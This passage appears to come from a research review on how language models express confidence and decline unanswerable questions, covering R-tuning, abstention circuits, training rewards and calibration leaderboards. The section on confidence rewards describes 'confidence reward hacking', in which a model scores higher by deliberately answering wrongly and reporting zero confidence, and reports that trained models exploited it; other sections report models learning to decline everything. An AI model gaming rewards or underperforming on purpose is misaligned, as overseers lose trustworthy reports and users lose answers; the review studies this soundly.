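| Fine-tuned on mixed documents | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 0.189 |

The model fine-tuned on irrelevant documents made the best decisions about when to decline. The model with the best Brier score never declined, so a developer who chose among these versions by calibration would have picked one that answered even the questions beyond its knowledge. R-tuning raised the share of good outcomes but worsened the Brier score.

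The contrast was greater when one of the ten documents was relevant. The original model had a Brier score of 0.079, and the version fine-tuned on irrelevant documents had 0.164 because it sometimes declined even though the relevant document contained the answer. These Brier scores cover refusals as well as answers, so some of the differences may come from the confidence attached to refusals, a problem that also affected Setiawan's results.

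R-tuning seems to have made the model less capable as well as changing when it declined. When the model was given no documents, its accuracy on questions the original model could answer fell from 57.9% to 44.4%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training sacrificed some of the model's knowledge to make it refuse more readily.

### An extra option

The list of permitted answers can have an equally large effect. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano, 1,000 logic problems. Each problem stated premises and a conclusion, and the model had to judge the conclusion true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, although every problem had a definite answer.

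Ling and colleagues found that the wording of the extra option hardly mattered. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", changed the share of problems on which a model chose the option by at most 6.2 percentage points. One model's response included the explanation that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". Moving the option within the list also made little difference. But on ordinary multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and other subjects, adding an "Unknown" option had little effect, and no model chose it on more than 7.4% of the questions in any set.

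Ling and colleagues then retested the models on the problems where they had chosen "Unknown", this time without that option. The models got about 66% of them right, compared with 50% for guessing. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could have answered the first time.

That conclusion is too strong for many of the problems. If a model either works out the answer or guesses between two options at random, 66% accuracy means that it worked out about a third of the answers and guessed the rest. The models' accuracy on the full set without the extra option was higher, at about 79%, so they had tended to choose "Unknown" on harder problems. Whether they were wrong to do so depends on the penalty for an error. At 66% accuracy, answering is better than abstaining if an error loses 1 point, but worse if it loses 3.

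"Unknown" can also be a mistaken answer rather than an abstention. Both sets of logic problems use it as a standard third label, for conclusions that the premises neither prove nor rule out. When asked why they had abstained, the models replied in 94.6% to 100% of cases that the problem could not be answered. Ling and colleagues read this as a failure of self-knowledge, but a model that had wrongly concluded that the premises were insufficient would give the same reply, and it could be confident that "Unknown" was correct. This might explain why the option had so little effect on the multiple-choice questions, where one of the listed answers is plainly meant to be right.

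The models' written reasoning counts against this explanation in some cases. An automated classifier judged that the reasoning behind 40.6% of these replies supported the correct answer, even though the model chose "Unknown". The classifier makes many mistakes, so the true share is uncertain. Some of these replies probably came from not knowing the answer, and others probably came despite reasoning that supported the correct one. An evaluator who counts every "Unknown" as an admission of ignorance will mix the two together.

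### Recognizing a name

A model's familiarity with a name can influence whether it declines to answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many components, to look for components that responded only to known names or only to unknown ones.

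Some components distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names across all four kinds of name. One responded to unfamiliar names such as "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "Turquoise Submarine", but not to LeBron James or the Beatles' "Yellow Submarine". At this stage, the evidence showed only that the component's response correlated with unfamiliar names.

To test whether the "unknown" component causes a model to decline, Ferrando and colleagues strengthened it while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B processed 100 questions about unfamiliar names. The model declined almost all of them, far more than when the researchers strengthened randomly chosen components. The same change also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

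These interventions show that a signal about familiarity can cause a model to decline. They are weaker evidence about how much this signal causes declining in normal use, because the added signal was about twice as large as the model's ordinary internal activity at the point where it was added.

Chat models may decline by default, and recognizing a name may cancel that default. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, internal components linked to being unable to answer are active at the start of any chat. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it can find no record of him. When the question is about Michael Jordan, components linked to familiar people suppress the "can't answer" components, and the model answers "basketball". Strengthening the familiarity components during the Batkin question makes the model name an apparently random sport. However, strengthening the components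 for unfamiliar names isn't enough to make it decline the Jordan question, so this explanation is incomplete.

A model can recognize a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. Claude 3.5 Haiku recognizes Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, but when asked for one of his papers, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Weakening the components that track familiarity eventually made it decline. Conversely, an unfamiliar name might make a model decline a question it could answer, such as what currency people use in a French village it has never come across.

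Models are sometimes less confident about unfamiliar subjects. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about invented countries, confidence separated them from real ones with an AUROC of 0.90, because the model was less confident about unfamiliar names. Questions with false assumptions about familiar things had no such names to lower its confidence.

### When the signal to abstain is too weak

A model may have an internal signal that it should decline and answer anyway. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how this happens in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. They sorted the tokens that could come first in a reply into those that begin an abstention and all the others, and used the model's raw scores for them to define

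margin = highest score of any other token − highest score of a token that begins an abstention.

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25 on one such question and answered it.

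To find which parts of each model were responsible, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on every attention head and MLP sublayer, the main processing units of these models. They tuned all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, first while pushing the gates open and then while pushing them shut. They counted a unit as part of the circuit if its gate did not move the way it was pushed. In the median model, the circuit contained 5.2% of the units. Units that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining.

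Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because the push to abstain comes too late and is too weak to reverse the earlier push to answer. They base the claim about strength on experiments in which they amplified the models' abstention units. When they amplified these units by up to three times, the share of unanswerable questions that the models leaned towards answering fell from 29.6% to 19.7%. But the share of answerable questions on which the models leaned towards abstaining rose from 32.0% to 41.5%, so the models became more cautious in general. Even when these units were amplified a thousandfold, the models still answered some unanswerable questions.

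The claim about timing has less support. Nguyen and colleagues infer it from the position of the units and how the margin builds up through the layers. They didn't move the abstention signal to an earlier layer, so they can't tell whether an earlier signal of the same strength would have succeeded.

Another of their results shows that the names of the two groups are only approximate. When they removed the units that supposedly favour answering, many more decisions switched from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than the other way round (3.4%). Removing these units also made the margin worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, lowering AUROC by 0.17 on average. The units seem to help the model tell the two kinds of question apart rather than simply push it to answer.

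All of these experiments concern unanswerable questions. A model that gives the wrong date for a real event may do so for different reasons.

### Safety refusals

A safety refusal depends on what the user asks for. Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but it declines to write one for using them together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Refusing requires knowledge of chemistry, so a model with less of it might have complied.

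Ferrando and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both keep safety refusals apart from the behaviour they study. Pooling the two, as broad definitions of abstention allow, can make very different models look the same. Suppose a test contains 800 factual questions and 200 harmful requests:

| | Factual questions declined | Harmful requests declined | Pooled refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 of 800 (10%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 26% |
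| Model B | 240 of 800 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 26% |

Model A rarely abstains and usually refuses harmful requests, while Model B does the reverse. The pooled rate of abstentions and safety refusals can also change when abstention doesn't. If an update to Model A halved its safety refusals to 90, its pooled rate would fall from 26% to 17%, and a reader might wrongly conclude that it had become less willing to admit ignorance.

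Pooling can even hide a strong link between confidence and abstention. Suppose Model A's confidence averages 0.2 on the 80 factual questions it declines and 0.7 on the 720 it answers, and its confidence in the information behind the harmful requests is 0.9. Among the factual questions, confidence is clearly lower on those it declines. But over the whole test, its confidence averages 0.68 on everything it declines and 0.71 on everything it answers, so confidence appears almost unrelated to declining.

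Separating harmful requests from factual questions in advance solves most of this problem, but a model may also refuse a harmless question, such as one about the safe dose of a medicine, because it resembles a harmful one. The wording of the reply may not reveal the reason, so an evaluator could put the answer in the prompt and ask again. A model that declined for lack of information should now answer, as Qwen2.5-7B did when Zhou and colleagues gave it one relevant document. A safety refusal is more likely to persist because the request hasn't changed.

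## How does training change calibration and declining?

Developers train a language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In post-training, developers refine its replies using example answers, preferences between pairs of answers, and rewards for answers that a program can check. Either phase can change how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how often it declines to answer, but improving one of these behaviors doesn't guarantee improving the other.

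### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Kalai and colleagues argue that a language model that makes no errors can't be calibrated. They are describing the calibration of the text a model generates, which is different from the calibration of its confidence in an answer. Their argument therefore doesn't conflict with the threshold rule, which lets a model with calibrated confidence decline every question it would probably get wrong.

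A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible piece of text. To measure text calibration, Kalai and colleagues take all the texts whose probability under the model exceeds a small cut-off. They compare how often the model generates one of these texts with how often they occur in the training data:

δ = |share of the model's output − share of the training data|.

If these texts make up 85% of the model's output and 80% of the training data, δ is the difference, 0.05. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, while the two shares differ, raising or lowering the probability of the whole group would improve the model's predictions. A δ near zero is a weak condition, since a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability also has a δ of 0.

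A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. But if only 10% of the replies in its training data are "I don't know", it generates that reply ten times as often as the data does, and δ is 0.9. It is therefore badly miscalibrated as a model of text. The calibration of its confidence in its answers is undefined because it never answers.

A useful system can also have calibrated confidence without having calibrated text. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. If it reported 100% confidence in each answer, its ECE would be 0. Its δ would still be large if the training data contained many facts missing from the database, since the program would never generate them. The title of a forerunner of this work, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*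 (2023), therefore applies only to text calibration. A model with calibrated confidence can still decline the questions it is unsure about.

### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. Einstein's birthday appears in many places, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to give false dates for at least 20% of birthdays.

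The reasoning relies on an estimate, going back to Alan Turing, that the chance of the next observation being new is roughly the share of observations seen exactly once. If one in five birthday statements concerns a person mentioned nowhere else, about one in five new questions will concern a person whose birthday the model has never seen. A text-calibrated model gives a date about as often as its training data does, and a guess among 365 dates is almost always wrong.

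In the full theorem, s is the share of training examples that are one-off facts, m is the number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With s = 0.2, 100 million training examples and δ = 0, the right-hand side is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, so the 20% in the example is rounded. Raising δ, the last term, to 0.15 lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate to 0.03. A developer can therefore reduce false dates by training the model to say "I don't know" more often than its training data does, which makes it a worse predictor of that data.

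The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each fact is independent of the others, and that there is only one way to write it. It still holds if the data includes "I don't know" replies, so cleaning up the data and adding such replies wouldn't remove the problem. The bound gives no information about facts that are repeated often, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't explain why models are notorious for making up references to publications, since most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles.

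The bound is consistent with a model having accurate confidence even when it invents a date. A good predictor faced with an unfamiliar name would spread its probability over all 365 dates, leaving about 0.3% for each. Its token-probability confidence would be low and accurate, but it would still output a date. This is because pretraining rewards matching the text and doesn't involve comparing confidence with a threshold for answering.

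### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage declining because they give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so even a poor guess scores higher on average than abstaining.

Two models might each correctly answer the same 60 of 100 questions. The first declines the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right. The second model has higher accuracy, 64% against 60%, although it made 36 errors and the first made none. Kalai and colleagues found a milder case on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, but its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. When prompted never to abstain, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

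Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so they could favour guessing without intending to. In the case study with four frontier models, a consistency check reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four, which would count against adopting it.

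Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy on these tests, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from the tests. They compared ways of scoring finished models. They did not train the same model under two grading rules and compare the results, which would test the claim more directly.

### What changes during post-training

Tulu 3's developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so researchers can measure the effects of each stage. The developers first fine-tuned the model on example replies, then trained it on preferences between replies, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward when a program verifies that its answer is correct. *AbstentionBench* compared the 8-billion-parameter checkpoints with the pretrained model they were built on, Llama 3.1 8B. Post-training as a whole improved accuracy and made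 the model decline more of the questions it should decline, except those that lacked necessary context. But the reinforcement learning stage reduced how often it declined the questions it should decline. Kalai and colleagues would predict this drop from a reward for correct answers, though the evidence comes from a single series of models.

Preference training can harm calibration while barely changing accuracy. Moon measured confidence at each training stage in OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, using 500 multiple-choice questions. Overconfidence here means the average probability of the chosen option minus the share of answers that were right. Between fine-tuning and preference training, overconfidence rose in all four families, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy changed by −0.005. With that rise in overconfidence, a model with 65% accuracy and 70% average confidence would go to about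 79% confidence if its accuracy stayed the same.

Preference training added overconfidence mostly by pushing the probabilities towards the extremes, and they still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. After temperature scaling, calibration error differed between the two stages by no more than 0.015, and AUROC by no more than 0.016. Moon cites a similar result from Kadavath and colleagues, whose models looked miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback until the researchers adjusted a single temperature. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, also show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse after it.

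Over the same stage, all four families improved their scores on short-answer questions under the stated scoring rule. This is compatible with the calibration results because the score depends on the replies a model writes, and nobody applied a threshold to its multiple-choice probabilities. The calibration results alone would suggest that preference training made the models worse at handling uncertainty. Even after the improvement, every checkpoint scored below zero at a threshold of 0.75. The four families are also less independent than they seem, because their preference data came from only two lineages.

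### Reasoning training

Reasoning models are trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Two papers from 2025 appear to disagree about whether this training helps a model deal with uncertainty. One found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately, and the other found that they are worse at declining to answer.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered six sets of questions and placed their confidence in one of ten bands. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure. This table shows two of those measures, with each reasoning model listed below its ordinary counterpart.

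| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| GLM-4, NonambigQA | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1, NonambigQA | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |

On TriviaQA, the reasoning model's ECE was a third of its counterpart's, but its AUROC was only slightly higher. Most of the gain came from lowering confidence that had been too high. Over 80% of Qwen2.5-Instruct's answers had confidence scores in the bands around 85% and 95%. GLM-Z1 had better calibration and discrimination than GLM-4 even though it got fewer answers right, so the improvement in confidence wasn't just a by-product of greater accuracy.

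Yoon and colleagues attribute the gains to the reasoning itself. Calibration improved steadily as a chain of reasoning grew longer, and it worsened when they removed passages in which the model explored alternatives or reconsidered earlier steps. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when worked examples in the prompt led them to reason this way. One limitation is that three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their own confidence until the experimenters forced them to.

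*AbstentionBench* tested what models do when a question has no proper answer. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. To create similar questions in mathematics and science, the paper removed the background information from existing problems. It compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on, pairing a version of DeepSeek R1 with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. It reports that abstention was 24% lower on average in the reasoning models, and that it was lower even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train such models most heavily.

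The reasoning models often supplied the missing information themselves. Some gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models register internally whether a problem has a solution but fail to abstain when it has none.

Yoon and colleagues found that longer reasoning made stated confidence more accurate. In *AbstentionBench*, allowing more reasoning tokens generally raised accuracy but reduced abstention further. These findings are compatible because Yoon and colleagues used questions with known answers and always asked for a confidence, while *AbstentionBench* used questions that a model should decline and left it to point out the problem unprompted. Doubts that come up during reasoning may make stated confidence more accurate when the prompt asks for it, but otherwise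 have no effect on the final answer.

Neither experiment measured stated confidence and abstention on the same questions, so they don't show that reasoning training improved stated confidence and worsened abstention in any single model. The size of the drop in abstention is also uncertain because an automated judge decided which replies were abstentions. The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. The models in both papers date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are better evidence about this kind of training than about how often current systems decline.

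### Rewards for accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can also target confidence or abstention directly. The formulas below show the reward for each outcome, where c is the model's stated confidence and t is the threshold.

| What the reward encourages | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate confidence only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | counts as wrong |
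| Accuracy and accurate confidence | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | counts as wrong |
| Abstention below a threshold | 1 | −t/(1 − t) | 0 |

A model rewarded only for accurate confidence, using the Brier score with its sign reversed, can get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose. Suppose it has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If it tries its best and reports 30% confidence, its expected reward is −0.3 × 0.49 − 0.7 × 0.09 = −0.21. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0%, its reward is 0. Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking".

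Damani and colleagues closed the loophole by adding 1 point for a correct answer, as in the third row. With a probability p of being right, a model that reports p now expects

p × [1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p) × p² = p².

At p = 30%, the expected reward is 0.09, more than the 0 the model would get by failing on purpose. The expected reward also rises with p, so the model benefits from becoming more accurate. But if the confidence penalty were twice as large, the expected reward would be p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one-half, and the model would again do better by failing on purpose on those harder questions.

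Tan and colleagues trained models with several such rewards on mathematics problems and on questions that require combining information from documents. They report that models trained on rewards with the loophole learned to exploit it on some questions, while rewards without it were resistant. Among the rewards without the loophole, some penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and models trained on these tended to be more overconfident than models trained on the others.

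Rewarding accurate confidence doesn't necessarily encourage a model to abstain. Under the formula from Damani and colleagues, an abstention that counts as wrong earns at most 0, while an answer with honestly reported confidence earns p² on average, where p is the model's chance of being right. Since p² is positive whenever p is above 0, the best strategy is to answer every question and report low confidence when the answer is likely to be wrong. This helps users decide which answers to reject, but it trains the model to leave that decision to them.

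Confidence training may still lead a model to abstain more if it uses a different method. Tan and colleagues cite Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), who used preference training to discourage a model from presenting claims as fact when it was unsure. That model also learned to abstain when unsure. The method targets how confident the model's answers sound, so it is closer to training a model to hedge than to rewarding an accurate confidence score.

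Training on confidence can also fail to produce a useful confidence score. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 to state a confidence close to its P(True), after adjusting P(True) to match accuracy. In two of three training runs, the model stated 29% for about 99% of its answers. This reduced its overconfidence and improved its Brier score, but the stated confidence no longer helped to identify the right answers. A threshold of 0.75 would have rejected every answer. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to state 14 different values. With a threshold of 0.75, it scored +0.074 per question, compared with 0 for declining every question.

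### Rewards for abstaining

The last formula in the table is the standard rule turned into a training reward. With this reward, the model doesn't have to report a confidence score.

This reward can teach a model to decline too often. With a penalty of 3 points per error, a model that is right 60% of the time but can't yet tell which answers are right loses an average of 0.6 points per question by answering, so the quickest way to improve its score is to decline everything. It then gets no more feedback about which questions it could have answered. This may be why reinforcement learning that offers abstention as an option can end with a model that always abstains, a result Moon reports from work by Che and colleagues (2026).

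Training a model for one penalty is easier than training it to adapt to whatever penalty the prompt states. Moon describes an experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) in which separate models, each trained for one penalty, did well at high penalties. A single model that was told the penalty responded to it only weakly. The specialized models may have learned a suitable level of caution for one set of stakes, which doesn't require working out a threshold.

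Abstention training also gives a model no direct incentive to report its confidence accurately, since the reward doesn't depend on any number the model states. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, for example, R-tuning made a retrieval model refuse more readily but worsened its Brier score. Fine-tuning on irrelevant documents could improve both refusal and the Brier score.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

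Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 to compare its confidence with a stated threshold. Moon trained the model on example replies rather than rewards, using 2,276 trivia questions, each paired with a scoring rule. For each question, Moon took the released model's P(True) for its own answer and adjusted it to match accuracy. When the prompt stated a threshold, the target reply was the answer if the adjusted P(True) exceeded the threshold and an abstention otherwise. Training used only two positive thresholds, 0.5 and 0.9. When the prompt had no rule, or had an instruction never to abstain, the target was always an answer.

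Moon then tested the model on 1,000 other questions, at the two thresholds used in training and at three new ones. Coverage was highest, at 31%, at t = 0.5, one of the training thresholds. It was 17% at t = 0.3, although a lower threshold calls for more answers. Above 0.5, coverage fell to 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and 0% at 0.9.

At 0.75, the model scored almost exactly 0 points per question, compared with −0.23 for the released version. It avoided losing points by answering almost nothing. It should have given all of the released model's correct answers with an adjusted P(True) above 0.75, but it withheld about 95% of them.

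Moon suggests that the model failed to generalize between the two thresholds it was trained on. At t = 0.9, only 3.3% of the training questions had an answer as their target, so that threshold was nearly an instruction to abstain. To test this explanation, Moon trained another version on four thresholds (0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). This table shows the coverage of both versions. For the last column, the prompt also included the line "Keep your reply to a few words."

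| Trained on | t = 0.3 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.75, with the brevity line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds | 17% | 31% | 1% | 93–94% |
| Four thresholds | 64% | 27% | 5% | 93% |

The version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, including at thresholds it wasn't trained on. Its decisions reversed as the threshold rose on 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the version trained on two thresholds. It scored better than always abstaining at the new thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, though not at 0.75.

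This version still failed a test that Moon had set before training it. At each new threshold, the model's decisions should have matched the training rule for that threshold better than the rule for a neighbouring threshold used in training, and they never did. The test is demanding, and failing it doesn't mean that the model ignored the threshold. The extra thresholds also may not have caused the improvement, because this version had 50% more training examples too, and Moon trained it only once.

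The brevity line is a more serious problem because it undid the abstention training in both versions. The line has nothing to do with the scoring rule or the chance of being right, so a model that compared its confidence with the threshold should hardly have reacted to it. When the prompt penalized errors instead of giving credit for abstaining, the version trained on two thresholds answered 32% to 42% of questions, and larger penalties didn't make it answer fewer. The training seems to have tied abstention to a particular form of prompt. Moon found no sign that abstention spread to prompts without a threshold, where the model abstained slightly less than before.

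Moon also examined how the version trained on two thresholds chose which questions to answer. It chose better than a simple policy based on surface features of the question, but no better than a control version trained with another model's P(True), which contains no information about what OLMo 3 knows. Moon concludes that the two-threshold version had learned "a difficulty prior", an estimate of which questions are hard for models in general, rather than knowledge of its own abilities.

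Qwen2.5-7B did better than OLMo 3 with the same two thresholds. At t = 0.75, which it hadn't seen in training, it scored +0.088 per question, up from −0.054 before training. Part of the reason may be that Qwen had many more examples of when to answer at a high threshold. At t = 0.9, an answer was the target for 29% of its training questions. Training on its own P(True) also led to slightly better choices than training on another model's. The improvement is based on one training run and 500 questions, but it shows that the failure on OLMo 3 isn't a general limit on what training can do.

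### Which examples teach a model to decline

Moon wrote targets for every question, but in ordinary fine-tuning only a small part of the data may have much effect on abstention. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to find that part for four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. They then had a score for each example, estimating how much it encourages or discourages abstention on questions with no known answer or with a false premise.

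In one example that scored as encouraging abstention, the prompt was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply was that a fictional character's number couldn't be provided. In another that scored as discouraging abstention, the prompt was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the reply was a confident comparison.

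Luo and colleagues then selected groups of high-scoring examples making up 2.5% of the fine-tuning data and retrained each model from the same starting point. Deleting the selected examples, or counting them twice, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the one the scores predicted. Rewriting the replies worked much better. The models declined more unanswerable questions when the researchers kept the questions but replaced the replies with abstentions, and fewer when the new replies encouraged answering. Rewriting the same number of randomly chosen examples had smaller effects.

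The scores identified examples where a different reply would change the model's behaviour, even though Luo and colleagues measured little effect when they removed the original replies or gave them more weight. This is weaker evidence than tracing an abstention to a single training example, because the interventions changed whole groups of examples at once. The effects also varied during training. In several models, rewriting the examples that had scored as encouraging abstention produced a large early change that gradually faded.

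Luo and colleagues drew the abstentions in the rewritten data from a pool of standard replies and did not match them to what each model knew. A model can therefore learn to decline more unanswerable questions by imitating a small set of examples, without any training on its confidence. Luo and colleagues found the same contrast between rewriting and reweighting for safety refusals.

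## Do models with better calibration scores decline better?

Comparisons between models give little reason to expect that the one with the lower calibration error on a leaderboard will be better at declining questions it can't answer. A model's calibration error depends heavily on how many questions it gets right, and models with similar calibration errors can decline at very different rates.

### Ten models on Humanity's Last Exam

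In RiskEval, Wang and colleagues measured calibration and decisions to answer or decline in the same ten models. The table gives their results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Policy consistency compares each decision with the model's stated confidence, so a model can raise it by overstating its confidence. The last column gives the average score, scaled to allow for the size of the penalty.

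| Model | ECE | Policy consistency | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.474 | 0.119 | −0.610 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.479 | 0.192 | −0.688 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.499 | 0.403 | −0.517 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.580 | 0.256 | −0.537 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.726 | 0.619 | −0.775 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.741 | 0.181 | −0.795 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.786 | 0.274 | −0.842 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 0.816 | 0.492 | −0.790 |
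| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.841 | 0.148 | −0.853 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.846 | 0.373 | −0.862 |

Across all ten models, the better-calibrated ones were, if anything, slightly less consistent in their policy (rank correlation −0.25). DeepSeek-V3.2-Think had the best calibration and the worst policy consistency. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best consistency, but its ECE was much higher than DeepSeek's.

The ten models include a clear counterexample, which is enough to show that a low ECE doesn't guarantee decisions that match stated confidence. But ten models are too few to show how the two are related in general, and a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.8 to +0.5. The models also aren't ten independent cases, since eight of them come from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek.

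In the last column, better-calibrated models also had better scores (rank correlation 0.87), but this correlation could arise without any model using its confidence to decide when to decline. These models rarely abstained, so their scores mostly reflect how many answers were right, and each extra right answer also lowers an overconfident model's ECE. For example, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3 Flash stated nearly the same average confidence (0.907 and 0.888), and their ECEs differ because roughly 7% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers were right, against about 39% for Gemini 3 Flash.

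The two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 are the closest the table comes to a controlled comparison. The version that reasons before answering had a much lower ECE and a better score, but lower policy consistency. Its average stated confidence was 0.761, compared with 0.847 for the other version, so under the threshold rule it should have abstained more often, but it still answered almost everything.

### Calibration error on a public leaderboard

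The best-known public figures for calibration come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which had 55 entries in November 2026. Scale Labs asks each model for a final answer and a confidence score, then calculates the model's root-mean-square calibration error. This is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. The leaderboard has no column for abstention.

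As a reference point, a model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of about 100 minus its percentage accuracy. The table includes this figure for some of the named models, all released by spring 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
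| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7% | 83 | 94 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a far lower calibration error than Llama 4 Maverick, but its greater accuracy could explain the whole difference. Gemini's error is only 3 points below what it would be if the model always claimed certainty, while Llama 4 Maverick's is 11 points below. Comparing models of similar accuracy is fairer. GPT-5.4 Pro is about as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and its error is 13 points lower. The second-ranked entry on the leaderboard has an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of only 20.

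The way Scale Labs chose the questions also inflates these errors. A short-answer question reached human review only if several leading models had failed it. This selection lowers accuracy without necessarily lowering confidence, so a model that is well calibrated on ordinary questions could look badly overconfident on these.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures declining more directly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. They describe the test as a measure of factual recall and "knowledge calibration", but they calculate the published scores from counts of right, wrong and unanswered questions, without using a confidence number.

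The net score is the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Declining costs nothing, so this is the usual scoring rule with a penalty of 1 point per error. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, also reports

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator of the hallucination rate is every question the model did not get right. A rate of 70% means that the model answered 70% of those questions wrongly and declined or partly answered the rest, not that 70% of all its answers were wrong.

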